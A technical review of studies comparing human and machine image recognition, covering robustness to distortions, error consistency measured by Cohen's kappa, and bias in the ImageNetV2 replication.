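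Δ = (mean log odds on distorted images − mean log odds on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images.

A large negative value means people found the distortion very hard. Models were usually more accurate than people on the easiest images, but people often did better under strong blur, as in 2021. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did not do detectably better than chance, so those conditions are of little use for comparing people with models.

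### Distortions that models have already seen

A high score on noisy pictures is weak evidence of generalisation if the model learned from noisy pictures. One result in the 2021 study suggests this problem. A group of networks called SimCLR, which learn without labels, was unusually good with noise and low contrast. Their developers had trained them on copies of images with altered colours and blur. Ordinary networks trained with labels on the same kind of copies did just as well, so learning without labels was not the reason for SimCLR's results.

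*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) objects that the distortions in standard tests may not be a distribution shift for models trained on the web, though they are for a network trained only on ImageNet. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. Recent models learn from LAION and similar collections, which contain hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the distortions used in ImageNet-C, a widely used distorted version of ImageNet, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage.

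The objection concerns ImageNet-C, but it also applies to the parts of model-vs-human that use noise and blur. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that CLIP had probably seen many greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but few like the cue-conflict images. Neither point proves that this exposure produced the high scores. Retraining the same model on a web collection with the distorted pictures removed would test this directly.

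Li and colleagues instead designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with another photograph of a similar colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image in short, bent vertical strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and misaligns the colours.
- **Luminance checkerboard** changes the brightness of the squares of a grid in a checkerboard pattern.
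- **Geometric shapes** covers the image with circles, stars and squares.
- **Stickers** pastes small pieces of other photographs all over it.

Each distortion has five strengths. Applying them to 4,368 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories gives 131,040 test images. To check that these are less like web pictures than the images in ImageNet-C, the researchers measured how much the features a network extracts from each test set differ from those it extracts from LAION. The difference was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

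For the human baseline, 19 students viewed pictures for 2.5 seconds each, more than ten times as long as in 2021, and then had two seconds to choose a category. They practised on other distortions, so the tested ones were new to them too. Each student judged 600 images covering two of the distortions, so only about six people saw any one distortion. The "best observer" in the table is the best of those six or so, and is a different person in different columns. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over the five distortion strengths, and guessing would give about 6%.

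| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best observer | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average observer | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
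| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |

The two EVA models beat the best observers by more than 11 points on average, but all of that lead comes from the luminance, shapes and stickers distortions. On the other three, EVA-02 averaged 63.3% and the best observers 64.0%. A person's score on 300 images has a margin of error of about five points, so on these three EVA-02 tied with the best observers and clearly beat the average one.

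This result supports the view that more data and larger models close the gap, despite Li and colleagues' objection. If recent models had done well on older tests only because they had seen the distortions before, they should have fallen well behind people on new distortions. The ResNet-50 fell well behind, but the leading models did not.

It is still unclear how new the distortions were to the models. EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden areas of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why they do so well on covered objects. That can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2, which also learns by filling in hidden areas, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes.

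Scaling up also didn't always help on LAION-C. A CLIP-based model trained on 400 million images scored 57.8%, and a larger one trained on about two billion scored 57.3%, although the two also differ in image resolution and the source of their images.

Training on the distortions themselves helped much more. After further training on 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions, the larger of these two models improved from 45.2% to 80.6% accuracy on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. So the right data can close this gap, and even take a model far past people. But the result also shows how much a model's score can rise once a distortion is in its training data, which was the original worry about noise and blur.

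### Multimodal models since then

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, scored between the average and the best human observers on LAION-C. Nobody appears to have published LAION-C scores for the multimodal models of 2026. Newer tests provide only some of the missing evidence. *OODBench* (2026), for example, still includes GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell from 86.7% on ordinary items to 74.9% and 58.9% on two sets chosen to be unlike common training data.

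*DistortBench* (2026) covers more recent models but tests whether they can name the distortion in a picture instead of the object. The best of 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, got 61.9% right, and GPT-5.4 got 51.6%. Individual people averaged 60.2%. A majority vote among people reached 65.7%, but on only 233 items, with a 95% interval of 59.4% to 71.5%. The best model is about level with a typical person at this task, but this isn't evidence that it can recognise objects through the distortions, since a model can detect blur without identifying what the picture shows.

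### Images that need a longer look

Undistorted photographs can be hard too, for instance because of poor lighting or an unusual angle. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured this difficulty by how long people need to look at an image to recognize the object. They took 2,500 images from ImageNet's validation set and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs people took of objects in their homes. The images came from 50 classes, such as hammers and teddy bears, and the researchers cropped each one around the object.

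Online participants saw each image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for ten seconds. They then saw a scrambled image and chose one of 50 names for the object, with no time limit. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. An image's difficulty is its minimum viewing time, the shortest duration at which most people name the object correctly. After removing faulty images, the researchers had about 200,000 answers for 4,771 images.

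Most images were easy, and Mayo and colleagues estimate that these account for nearly 90% of the performance that current benchmarks measure. The few hard images can still produce most of the errors. For example, if a model classifies 98% of the easy nine tenths correctly and 72% of the hard tenth, its overall accuracy is 95.4%, and the hard images account for 2.8 of the 4.6 percentage points of error.

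The next table shows model accuracy, in percent, on the images that people recognised after 17 milliseconds and on those that needed ten seconds.

| | ImageNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 49.0 | 76.1 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8 | 72.7 | 85.5 | 30.7 |
| ResNet-50, 1.3 million images | 94.4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-50, 940 million images | 96.2 | 77.9 | 94.0 | 47.2 |
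| ViT-S | 95.0 | 58.6 | 83.8 | 23.5 |
| ViT-L | 98.8 | 80.7 | 96.6 | 44.9 |
| CLIP, smaller | 95.6 | 48.6 | 88.9 | 33.6 |
| CLIP, larger | 98.1 | 72.3 | 97.4 | 70.1 |

Larger models and more data improved accuracy on hard images. ResNet-152 was 24 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on the hard ImageNet images, while both had little room to improve on the easy ones. Training a ResNet-50 on 940 million images instead of 1.3 million raised its accuracy by 13 points on hard ImageNet images and 20 points on hard ObjectNet images.

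Mayo and colleagues are nevertheless pessimistic about most models because they look at the difference in accuracy between the two collections. People do about equally well on both. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones on ObjectNet's easy images, but not on its hard ones. Between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, the difference shrank from 18 to 8 points on easy images but grew from 28 to 42 on hard ones. Between the smaller and larger ViT, it fell from 11 points to 2 on easy images and stayed at about 35 on hard ones.

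CLIP was the exception. Its difference on hard images fell from 15 points to 2. The experiment's design could explain part of this. The researchers gave every model except CLIP extra training on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes, which may have raised the other models' ImageNet scores more than their ObjectNet scores. But CLIP's larger version had by far the highest accuracy in the table on hard ObjectNet images, which the difference in training can't explain.

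Twelve people repeated the test in a laboratory on 200 of the images. With ten seconds per image, they made almost no errors, even on the hardest ones. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the hardest group includes only images that most online participants eventually recognised. A model that gets 45% or 70% of these images right still misses many objects that people can recognise if they have time.

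These results also limit what we can conclude from model-vs-human, where people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Most people fail to recognise the images in the ten-second group when they see them for 250 milliseconds. The models of 2021 had matched people's ability to recognise images at a glance, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

### Equal accuracy without equal methods

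The view that scale closes the gap can mean that models become as accurate as people on distorted images, or that they also recognise objects the way people do. The evidence supports the claim about accuracy for many distortions, including some that were probably not in the models' training data. It doesn't yet support that claim for strong blur, or for photographs that take people several seconds to recognise.

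The LAION-C results give little support to the claim about method. At the strongest setting, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the best models use the part of the background that is still visible. If so, the models' lead over people on these images comes partly from a shortcut. Many of GPT-4o's errors on these images, by contrast, came from naming something in the stickers.

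People and models find some of the same images hard. Mayo and colleagues found that when images took people longer to recognise, a ResNet-50 learned them later in training, reached its final answers for them in later layers, and failed after much smaller changes to them. But together these three measures predicted which of three difficulty levels an image belonged to only 47.7% of the time. Finding the same images hard also would not prove that people and models recognise images in the same way, because a badly lit photograph contains less information for any observer. Comparing individual errors is a closer test, and in their analysis of the 2021 data Xu and colleagues found no model whose errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

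## Do people and models fail on the same items?

If most remaining errors come from wrong labels or unreadable pictures, careful people and a good model should be marked wrong on many of the same items. If the model relies on a shortcut, it should fail on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, which may not be hard for people. Error rates can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have to compare answers item by item and account for the overlap expected by chance.

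### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced the usual method in *Beyond accuracy*. They mark every answer right or wrong and ignore which wrong answer it was. The observed agreement is the share of items on which two observers are both right or both wrong. Some agreement is unavoidable, since two observers who are each right 95% of the time will mostly be right together. Suppose their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and they make their errors independently. They are then both right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so the expected agreement is

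expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, divided by the most there could be. Statisticians know the formula as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

In the 2014 ImageNet experiment, for example, Karpathy and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 of 1,500 images and both wrong on 30, so their observed agreement was 1,382/1,500, or 0.921. Karpathy's accuracy was 0.949 and GoogLeNet's was 0.932. Their expected agreement is therefore 0.949 × 0.932 + 0.051 × 0.068, or about 0.888, and κ is (0.921 − 0.888)/(1 − 0.888), or about 0.30 with unrounded figures. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about five images rather than 30.

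A κ of 0 means that two observers share as many errors as expected by chance, a negative κ means that they share fewer, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. Pairs of people do not reach 1, because people blink, click on the wrong icon and know different things. Researchers therefore compare a model with the human–human ceiling, the average κ between pairs of people who saw the same items. A model at the ceiling shares errors with a person about as much as another person does.

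The 2014 data also allow a rough estimate of that ceiling. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, their κ was about 0.23, lower than Karpathy's with GoogLeNet. The difference is too uncertain to show that GoogLeNet's errors matched Karpathy's better than a second person's did. The usual formula for kappa's sampling error gives a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.43 for the two people and 0.20 to 0.39 for Karpathy and GoogLeNet. Many of the human errors also came from overlooking one of the thousand classes, and there is no reason to expect two people to overlook the same ones.

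Wrong labels raise κ, because both observers are marked wrong when a label describes nothing in the picture. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed about five of Karpathy's errors and five of GoogLeNet's to wrong labels. If those were the same five images, leaving them out lowers κ from 0.30 to 0.26.

Wrong labels inflate κ more when the observers are more accurate. Suppose 2% of a test's labels are wrong, and two models each make real errors on 2% of the other items, independently of each other. Each model then has a measured error rate of about 4%, half of it from the labels, and their κ is about 0.5. A high κ between two very accurate observers on an uncorrected test may therefore come only from wrong labels.

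### Sixteen networks and ten observers

Geirhos and colleagues avoided this problem by using mostly altered pictures, made from clear photographs of known objects. They compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Ten people judged 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, along with 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. Two people judged ordinary photographs. For cue-conflict images, an answer counted as correct if it matched the shape.

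| Pair of observers | κ on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| Two people, on average | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a network designed to imitate the visual areas of the primate brain, and its developers described it as the best model of those areas at the time. Its errors were hardly more similar to people's than expected by chance, but they were very similar to those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

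Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were no more consistent with people on cue-conflict images or line drawings. They were more consistent on silhouettes and less consistent on ordinary photographs. In all three experiments with altered images, the networks agreed with each other more than people did. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

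### How unequal accuracy limits kappa

The low κ values are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look, though it may well be right. ResNet-50 named the shape in 18% of the cue-conflict images, while people averaged about 78%. With accuracies this far apart, one must be right where the other is wrong on many images, regardless of which images each gets wrong. Observed agreement can be at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Here that limit is about 0.40, and expected agreement is 0.32. For a person of average accuracy, κ therefore can't exceed (0.40 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32), or about 0.12. ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half of that maximum.

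ResNet-50 was right on 14% of line drawings and people on 87%, so the limit there is about 0.05. A value near zero mostly reflects the network's inability to recognise line drawings, which the accuracies already show.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that many comparisons in the model-vs-human data (the 52 models and 90 observers tested on distorted photographs) have this problem. Pairs of people usually have similar accuracies, so their κ can be higher. The limit also applies to models that are more accurate than people. If a person makes 50 errors on 1,000 images and a model makes ten, κ is at most 0.32, even if the person also made all ten of the model's errors.

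The same limit complicates a result that seems to support the shortcut view. On cue-conflict images, a network with a shape bias of 21% had a κ of 0.068 with people, and one with a shape bias of 81% had a κ of 0.195. Making a network rely on shape may have made its errors more like people's. But shape answers count as correct on these images, so the second network was also closer to people in accuracy, which alone would raise the limit on κ.

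### The copying model

Klein and colleagues give κ a more concrete meaning. Imagine that a second observer copies the first one's result on a share c of the items, being right when the first is right and wrong when the first is wrong. On the rest, the second observer answers independently with the same accuracy. Their agreement is then c + (1 − c) × expected. Putting this into the formula for κ gives

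κ = (c + (1 − c) × expected − expected) / (1 − expected) = c.

If two observers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.3 is the agreement they would show if one copied the other's result on 30% of the items and their results on the rest were independent. Observers don't really copy each other, but treating κ as the share of copied results shows how large a given value is.

When accuracies differ, κ equals the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies and on who copies whom. For Karpathy and GoogLeNet, the κ of 0.30 corresponds to copying 34% of results if GoogLeNet copied Karpathy, and 26% if Karpathy copied GoogLeNet. The factor is 1 if the copied observer is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models of different accuracy on images that people classify correctly about half the time.

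A classifier near human accuracy on an ordinary test is in a very different situation, because each shared error changes κ much more. If two observers are each right on 990 of 1,000 images, they would share an average of 0.1 errors by chance. One shared error gives a κ of 0.09, two give 0.19, and each further one adds another 0.10. If both were right on only 750 images, each extra shared error would add just 0.005. κ is zero when only one of the observers makes no errors, and undefined when neither makes any.

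As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 items per observer and accuracies around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Researchers therefore study shared errors on pictures hard enough to produce many of them. The measure can hardly test the assumption that the results also apply to the few percent of ordinary photographs that classifiers still get wrong.

### Which differences survive resampling

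Earlier studies reported κ without margins of error. Klein and colleagues estimate them by bootstrapping. They draw items at random from the original results, with replacement, until they have as many as before, and then recompute κ. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. In their simulations, the interval for a pair with a true κ of 0.5 still spans about 0.2 at 400 items. That is roughly equal to the difference between human–human and human–model consistency in the model-vs-human data, where single conditions had 160 to 640 images.

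Averaging over all the conditions makes the final scores more stable, and the main result of that study held up. People were more consistent with each other than any of the 52 models was with people. A version of CLIP ranked highest, but the models' exact positions meant little because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The rough order was fairly stable, since a resampled ranking kept about 94% of model pairs in their original order (a Kendall's τ of 0.88).

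Klein and colleagues also examined Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how closely they resemble the brain. Brain-Score uses the same human data. The models' original answers were not available, so the researchers estimated the intervals with the copying model. Any of the top ten models could have been the second best.

### Difficulty as people experience it

The 2021 averages mix mild and severe distortions, which is one of their weaknesses. Xu and colleagues used their scale of human difficulty to sort the conditions into four groups, called reference, near, far and extreme. They excluded the extreme group, in which people only guess, from the comparison.

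They then tested 31 models and divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people in the same condition. Besides κ, they used a stricter measure, which is how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on items both got wrong, corrected for chance. The two measures can differ, as when contrast is very low and people agree well about which pictures are hard but seldom mistake them for the same thing.

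Which kind of model errs most like people depends on the difficulty. In the near group, convolutional networks matched people's errors better than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate. In the far group, the transformers matched people's errors better, and with strong blur or noise the convolutional networks' κ fell almost to zero. Image–text models such as CLIP did well in both groups. None of the 31 models agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other, even in the near group, where accuracies are high and fairly similar.

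In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate one possible cause, the way a network learns. They trained copies of one network on the same data, varying only how much the training rewarded classifying pictures and how much it rewarded modelling what pictures look like. In all six comparisons with people, including error consistency on distorted images, a mixture came closer to people than either extreme. They give a human ceiling of about 0.39 for error consistency, taken from the 2021 study.

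### Four models at the human ceiling

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, report a more favourable result for some recent models. They tested 45 models, 23 of them closed commercial multimodal models, on 80 of the 160 silhouettes and compared them with the ten original observers. Instead of averaging κ over single people, they compared each model with the share of observers who were right on each image. Calling this share p, and letting m be 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, they show that

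κ = 2 × covariance(m, p) / (1 − expected).

A model therefore gets a high κ if it succeeds on the silhouettes that most people recognise and fails on those that most people miss. The table shows 11 of the 45 models.

| | Accuracy (%) | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 71.9 | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 0.315 |
| CLIP | 75.0 | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8 | 0.365 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.0 | 0.452 |
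| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1 | 0.493 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1 | 0.478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5 | 0.319 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average observer. Four of those, the three GPT models in the table and Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human ceiling for κ. The other 30 stayed below it, with a median κ at 78% of the ceiling. Accuracy was a poor predictor of consistency with people. SigLIP was 12 points more accurate than people but shared fewer errors with them than LLaVA-1.5, which was slightly less accurate than people.

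Eighty images and ten observers are a small sample. At 72% accuracy, a typical person made only about 22 errors, and κ between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The four leaders are also the highest of 45 noisy scores, so some of them probably benefited from luck. Athreya and Malladi claim only parity with people for Claude Opus 4.6, since its interval includes the ceiling. Its successor, Opus 4.7, has one of the lowest values among the commercial models. Either the errors of newer versions do not steadily become more human-like, or much of the difference is noise.

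This result conflicts with Xu and colleagues' less than it seems to. Their 31 models include CLIP and BLIP but none of the commercial ones, so they did not test the four at the ceiling. The results do differ for CLIP-type models, which appear in both studies. CLIP reached 93% of the human ceiling on silhouettes, but no version of it came close to the ceiling on distorted photographs.

The pictures probably explain part of this, because silhouettes were the only kind of altered image on which more accurate networks were more consistent with people in 2020. How the networks' answers were obtained may explain more. Athreya and Malladi used the other 80 silhouettes to teach each plain image network the 16 categories, so ResNet-50 had in effect been trained on silhouettes. It got 74% of them right, compared with 54% in the 2020 experiment. Testing the four leading models on Xu and colleagues'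 distorted photographs would show whether their agreement with people extends beyond silhouettes.

### A challenge from inside the network

Scoring answers only as right or wrong discards a lot of information. Two observers may both say "cat", though one was confident and the other nearly chose "dog". In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compare the internal activity behind the answers. For a pair of classes, such as cars and boats, they find the direction in each observer's activity that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, and images near the middle are the uncertain ones. Within each class, they correlate the two observers' decision variables, correcting for measurement noise. A high correlation means that both observers find the same cars the most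 boat-like.

They applied this to recordings from two macaques that had looked at 3,200 images in eight classes, using 100 neurons per animal from two areas of the visual cortex. The correlation between the monkeys was 0.57. The correlation between the monkeys and 43 ImageNet-trained networks averaged 0.29, and it was lower for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. Training on larger collections didn't raise the average, which was 0.24. Training on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool the network, gave 0.27.

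These results also leave a gap between models and primates. Qian and colleagues question earlier conclusions drawn from κ about the size of that gap and about agreement among models. They reanalysed the human data on line drawings and found that κ was low mainly where accuracies were far apart. They also attribute some of the earlier advantage of models trained on huge collections to accuracy, since these models are more accurate on altered images and their κ with people can therefore be higher.

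Qian and colleagues also found that the high agreement among networks came partly from a shared bias. Suppose two networks answer "bottle" to every line drawing. Both are right on the bottles and wrong on everything else, so their κ is 1, even if they have nothing else in common. The networks in the 2020 study favoured certain categories because its researchers had computed the 16 answers by averaging the probabilities of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When Qian and colleagues trained a new final step for the 16 categories, this excess agreement largely disappeared. On the monkey data, κ averaged 0.23 between networks. It was 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys.

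The new measure is based on two animals that were only watching the screen, and it assumes that a brain or network reads its own activity in the best linear way. It also does not measure people directly. Still, it casts doubt on the claim that networks resemble each other much more than people do, and it supports the claim that networks differ from primates.

### Errors that models share

Other studies using different methods found substantial agreement among models. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) used 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained thirteen models on crowd workers' error-prone labels, and all thirteen were more accurate (84.5% to 90.0%) than three sets of the workers' labels (about 82%). The models' mistakes resembled one another more than they resembled people's, even when the models had different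 architectures or learned from different workers' labels.

Liu and colleagues then sorted the images by how many of the other models got them right. A model's accuracy rose with that share (slope 1.00), while human accuracy hardly changed (slope 0.08). People were more accurate than models on the images where models were least confident. But models also did worse on images that took people longer or that people disagreed on.

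Careless labelling may explain part of the contrast. Karpathy got 94% on CIFAR-10, so many of the workers' errors were probably slips that had little to do with the picture. Such slips occur at random and lower people's agreement with models and with each other.

Models agree on ImageNet partly because many images leave little room for disagreement. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2022) found that, apart from label errors, 46% of the validation images were "trivial", meaning all the models they studied classified them correctly, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning all the models got them wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% could reveal a difference between two models. If two networks with 76% accuracy answered independently on those remaining images, their κ over the whole set would still be about 0.5. People were 81% accurate at telling which images were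 trivial and which were impossible for the networks.

Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. It used a measure related to κ that compares the answers themselves and adjusts for each model's accuracy.

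Incorrect labels could cause some of this trend. As models improve, these labels account for a larger share of their counted errors, and two models that both give the true answer on a mislabeled item appear to share a mistake. Correcting the labels and recomputing the agreement would show how much of the trend is real.

### When one model checks another

Shared errors cause practical problems when developers use one model to check or grade another's work, as they increasingly do. Suppose a classifier and a checker each get 5% of 10,000 items wrong, and a person reviews every item on which they disagree. Under the copying model, the checker also fails on a fraction κ + (1 − κ) × 0.05 of the classifier's 500 errors.

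| κ between classifier and checker | Errors the checker also gets wrong | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 475 |
| 0.3 | 168 | 332 |
| 0.7 | 358 | 142 |

With many classes, the checker may expose a few more errors, because two wrong answers can differ. But accuracy alone is a bad basis for choosing a checker. A person who gets 10% of the items wrong, independently of the classifier, would expose 450 of the 500 errors, over three times as many as a model with half that error rate and a κ of 0.7. The person would also dispute about 950 correct answers, compared with 142 for the model. Real people's errors are not fully independent of a model's, so 450 is optimistic. Still, Liu and colleagues found that a simple combination of people and models was more accurate than people alone, models alone or two models together.

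Looking for disagreement between models can also miss errors when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the wrong answer correct, so a developer who relies on that judge will overestimate the model and have no disagreement to investigate.

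### Same errors, same method?

Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. They compare Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that go through different steps but always produce the same list. Two classifiers could likewise fail on the same photographs for different reasons. In a very dark picture, for example, one may miss the animal's outline while the other misses the pattern of its fur. Athreya and Malladi's covariance formula shows the same limitation, since it depends only on whether the items that are hard for people are also hard for the model.

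Low consistency also needs careful interpretation. Two people with similar eyes and training reach a κ of only 0.33 on cue-conflict images and 0.49 on silhouettes, because their lapses of attention and lucky guesses fall on different items. A model that worked exactly as people do, lapses included, would score no higher. A low κ is good evidence of a different strategy only when it is clearly below the human ceiling and the accuracies are close enough to allow a higher value. Xu and colleagues' near group largely meets these conditions, but the 2020 line drawings do not.

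A match with people can establish little, as the four models at the ceiling on silhouettes show. A black silhouette has no colour, texture or background, so any observer who recognises it has to use the outline, and an outline that could be a dog or a bear is ambiguous for everyone. Agreement on silhouettes shows that these models can use outlines roughly as people do when nothing else is available. In an ordinary photograph, the same models could still rely on other cues, such as fur or grass.

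## Does human-level accuracy carry over to newly collected data?

A test score is useful mainly as a forecast of how a classifier will do on other pictures. For years, researchers had measured their ImageNet models on the same 50,000 validation images and kept whatever raised the score, so some of the progress might have been specific to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building the test a second time.

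### A second ImageNet test

Recht and colleagues went back to Flickr, a photo-sharing site the original team had used, repeated the documented searches, and took only pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers then checked the candidates by the original procedure. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share who picked it. The workers also judged some original validation images, so the researchers could measure old and new pictures in the same way.

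They wanted the new pictures to be as easy to recognise as the old ones, so they matched the selection frequencies within each class. If 30% of the original teapots had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, three of the ten new teapots came from that range. They removed wrong labels by hand and called the resulting set of 10,000 images, ten per class, ImageNetV2.

The table shows top-1 accuracy, in percent, for seven of the tested models. The last one uses a method from before neural networks became standard.

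| | Original test | ImageNetV2 | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

Every model lost accuracy on the newly collected data, generally 11 to 14 percentage points. With 10,000 images the margin of error is at most one point, so chance can't explain the drop. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

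The ranking, however, hardly changed, which is the main evidence against overfitting to the old test. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost the most on new pictures and dropped in the ranking. They lost slightly less than earlier models. Each point gained on the original test came with about 1.11 points on ImageNetV2, and with 1.69 points on a new test of 2,000 images that Recht and colleagues built for CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that this argument does not rule out tuning that inflates every model's score by the same amount.

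"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the drop in accuracy on its new images to their being slightly harder. To test how much difficulty matters, the paper uses three test sets drawn from the same pool of candidates, all correctly labeled.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
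| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A choice that most people would consider a detail of data cleaning moved the average model by 14 points.

### Was the new test harder by accident?

The first row of that table is odd because ImageNetV2's selection frequency was slightly higher than the 0.71 the original validation set scored with the same workers, yet models did much worse on ImageNetV2. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to noise in the workers' votes.

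They use coins to explain the problem. Suppose someone wants to match a pile of two-headed coins with coins from an ordinary pile. He flips each ordinary coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. The coins he keeps have the same record as the two-headed ones, but from then on they will land tails half the time. Flickr candidates are like the ordinary pile, because most of them are worse pictures of their class than the images in ImageNet, which had already passed a filter. A Flickr candidate picked by eight out of ten workers is therefore more likely to have got its votes by chance than an ImageNet image with the same score.

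Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple formula for the makeup of the matched set. It assumes that the candidates' true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, that ImageNet's follow one with α + 1 and β, and that n workers vote on each picture. The matched set is then a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has ImageNet's distribution and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 4/14 of the "matched" pictures, or 29%, are in effect unfiltered. Adding workers shrinks this share but never brings it to zero.

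Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new test was harder. They then reweighted ImageNetV2 to match the original. This reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7 when they used the 40 votes uncorrected, to 4.6 after a standard correction for the remaining noise, and to 3.6 (± 1.5) when they fitted curves to the true frequencies. The smallest figure depends on the fitted curves being right, though they name other biases that could shrink it further, such as workers who accept nearly everything.

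The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting. It lowers the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. At the low end of that range, 0.92, 8% of each accuracy gain on the old images would not carry over to the new ones. That effect would be small, but the original figures had seemed to rule it out.

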